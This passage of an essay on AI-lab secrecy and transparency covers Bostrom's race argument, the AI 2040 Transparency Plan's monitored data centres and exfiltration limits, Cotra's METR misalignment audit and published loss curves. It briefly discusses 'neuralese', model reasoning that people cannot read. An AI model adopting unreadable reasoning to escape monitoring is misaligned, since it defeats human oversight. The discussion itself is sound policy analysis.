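Bostrom reasoned that openness about code and science could narrow the gap between competitors. A developer with a short lead may have to choose between making its system safer and finishing first. In the invented example, if the lab pauses, copiers reach its level after three months if it is open and five if it is secret. Only the secret lab could therefore spend four months on a safety measure without losing first place.

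The two extra months help only if the lab uses them for safety. A commercial lab could as easily use them to sell its product or start the next model. The argument also assumes that the main danger comes from copiers. If the rival works independently, a lab slowed down by its own secrecy has less time to spare than it would if it were open.

Secrecy can also hide faults in the safety work that the lab wants more time to do. Bostrom thought openness about safety measures was probably good in both the short and long term, and a lab could follow his advice by publishing its safety methods and withholding the rest. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a technique such as RLHF is used to make models both safer and more capable.

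*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model of an AI race. Each team decides how much safety to give up for speed, and the fastest team wins but may cause a disaster. The danger rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows a competitor is close behind has a stronger reason to give up safety than one that is unsure. However, the teams in the model cannot make agreements, which later proposals for openness rely on.

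### Making nearly all AI research public

The most ambitious of these proposals is *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Its six authors include Greenblatt, whose formula for software progress is used throughout the earlier calculations. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, developers make all AI research public, and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. *AI 2040* recommends this course but doesn't predict that governments will follow it by default.

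Under the accompanying *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, research and training would take place in monitored data centres, separate from those that serve customers. Code, experiments and the models' written reasoning would go into a database that outsiders could query, and every answer would become public. Anyone could also buy computing time in the monitored data centres and run experiments on the newest models. Model weights, some training data and a few other sensitive details would stay hidden, even from the companies' own researchers.

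Limiting outgoing data to about one megabyte per second would help prevent theft of the weights. At that speed, a file the size of DeepSeek's V3, with 671 billion parameters stored at one byte each, would take almost eight days to transfer and would use the entire connection. A page of text describing a new training method would take a small fraction of a second, so the limit would not stop algorithmic insights from leaking, a limitation the plan accepts.

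The authors also compare full transparency with two stricter arrangements, and guess what share of algorithmic progress would leak under each.

| Arrangement | What may leave the research site | Estimated share that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything except weights and some data | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Redacted reports, weights for serving customers, and the researchers themselves | About 47% |
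| Algorithmic security | Weights for serving customers; researchers and auditors stay inside | About 14% |

The authors call these figures very rough and say they are not security experts. In the second row, even if researchers worked behind a guarded boundary and censors checked their reports, nearly half of the progress would escape, mainly in the memories of people going home. To bring the share down to 14%, a lab would have to keep its researchers from leaving or communicating with anyone outside. If these guesses are right, moderate secrecy imposes much of the isolation of strict secrecy but excludes rivals only modestly.

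The share could be lower if most progress comes from data, as it did in Patel and Han's small models, because the plan would keep a significant part of the training data private. But the plan would publish the programs that collect and filter data, which a competitor could use to build a similar dataset.

The proposal is meant to end labs' leads in methods. It argues that algorithmic advantages are labs' main protection against competitors, so labs race to find new ones. If everyone saw each discovery immediately, a lab would gain less by making it first. The proposal's example is "neuralese", a way for models to reason in internal numbers that people cannot read. A lab that fears a secret neuralese project elsewhere has reason to start its own. If it could see that nobody had one, it could decide not to.

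This argument is weaker if chips protect the leaders more than methods do. Labs might compete to buy chips instead, which is why the scenario also limits chips.

Publication would also weaken the incentive to pay for research. If a lab spends $500 million on experiments and its competitors can use the result the same day, it may prefer to wait for someone else to do the work. The AI Futures Project counts much of this loss, ordinarily a serious drawback, as a benefit because it wants slower algorithmic progress, partly so that there are fewer dangerous methods to leak. A lab could not try the arrangement alone, because it would give up its lead while its competitors kept theirs.

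### Cotra's assessment

In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) supports such transparency but doubts that it will happen. She had just spent months leading METR's study of internal AI systems at four companies. Her team had to write its questions in advance and show that each was related to misalignment risk. It could ask whether models reasoned in neuralese, and all four companies said they did not use such designs, but it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail.

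The companies' staff ran the answers past lawyers and communications departments, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss all the information. When the group could talk to more colleagues, "a whole host of new considerations and framings" came up. This is a rare first-hand report of what AI researchers lose through isolation. It concerns a safety study and comes from one participant, but she could compare the same work before and after the restrictions ended.

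Cotra thinks researchers at competing companies would make especially good critics, because they have the most relevant expertise and a motive to expose a rival's bad practices. Full transparency would let them do so immediately. But she also sees two large drawbacks. Governments would have to force very powerful companies to give up "ludicrously valuable" intellectual property, and the United States would have to surrender much of its lead over China. She adds in a footnote to *Total research transparency would be nice* that another large part of that lead comes from compute, which publication alone would not remove.

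She expects a more limited system in which outside auditors get deep access and publish what they can. METR does this kind of auditing, so she has a stake in it, though she also says that anything less than full transparency would make AI systems harder to trust.

### Two published loss curves

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic tried a much smaller exchange. Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed that labs use it to agree on limits. Each lab would promise not to pass a certain level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. He thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify letting competitors see the record.

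Perplexity is another way to express loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones.

Anthropic followed after Mowshowitz publicly called on it to do so. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's charts included three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. OpenAI's record had also included an unreleased model. Both companies thus revealed something customers could not have learned by testing their products.

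An exchange like this partly avoids the problem in the ten-lab example, because each company gets something in return. It works best among a few companies that can see whether the others have responded. Neither of the two companies had agreed to continue, though, and each could stop publishing when its next result was embarrassing or especially valuable.

Competitors learned that pretraining still brought large gains, which had been in doubt. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, cited press reports that the leading labs were disappointed with their latest large runs. He argued that if pretraining had reached a limit, more companies would catch up, and who moved beyond it would depend on new methods. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed OpenAI's record as rare evidence from a closed lab that gains were continuing. A rival that had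 been shifting money away from pretraining now had a reason to reconsider, even though OpenAI had not explained its methods.

gw also used the dates on the chart to estimate that five or six months separated the model OpenAI called Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining. That would be enough time for one large training run of three or four months. The estimate depends on a guess about which models shared a base, but it shows how outsiders can combine a published curve with earlier remarks by a company's staff.

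The curves left out much more than they showed. Cotra and Denain noted that OpenAI measured its models on private code, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. Mowshowitz pointed out that loss also depends on how a company divides text into tokens and which data it uses. Each curve therefore shows how quickly one company is improving, but it is hard to tell from the two which company is ahead. Kaplan stressed that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning. Based on Ivanov's estimate from open-weight models, a limit on loss could therefore at most halve the speed of progress, though the estimate may not hold for closed labs.

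OpenAI also chose when to publish the record, and released it only after the line on the chart had turned steep. Pachocki's safety argument may fully explain the timing, but a steep line also impresses investors and recruits. Competitors who saw the same chart in 2025 would have learned that OpenAI's base models were barely improving and that there was a chance to catch up.
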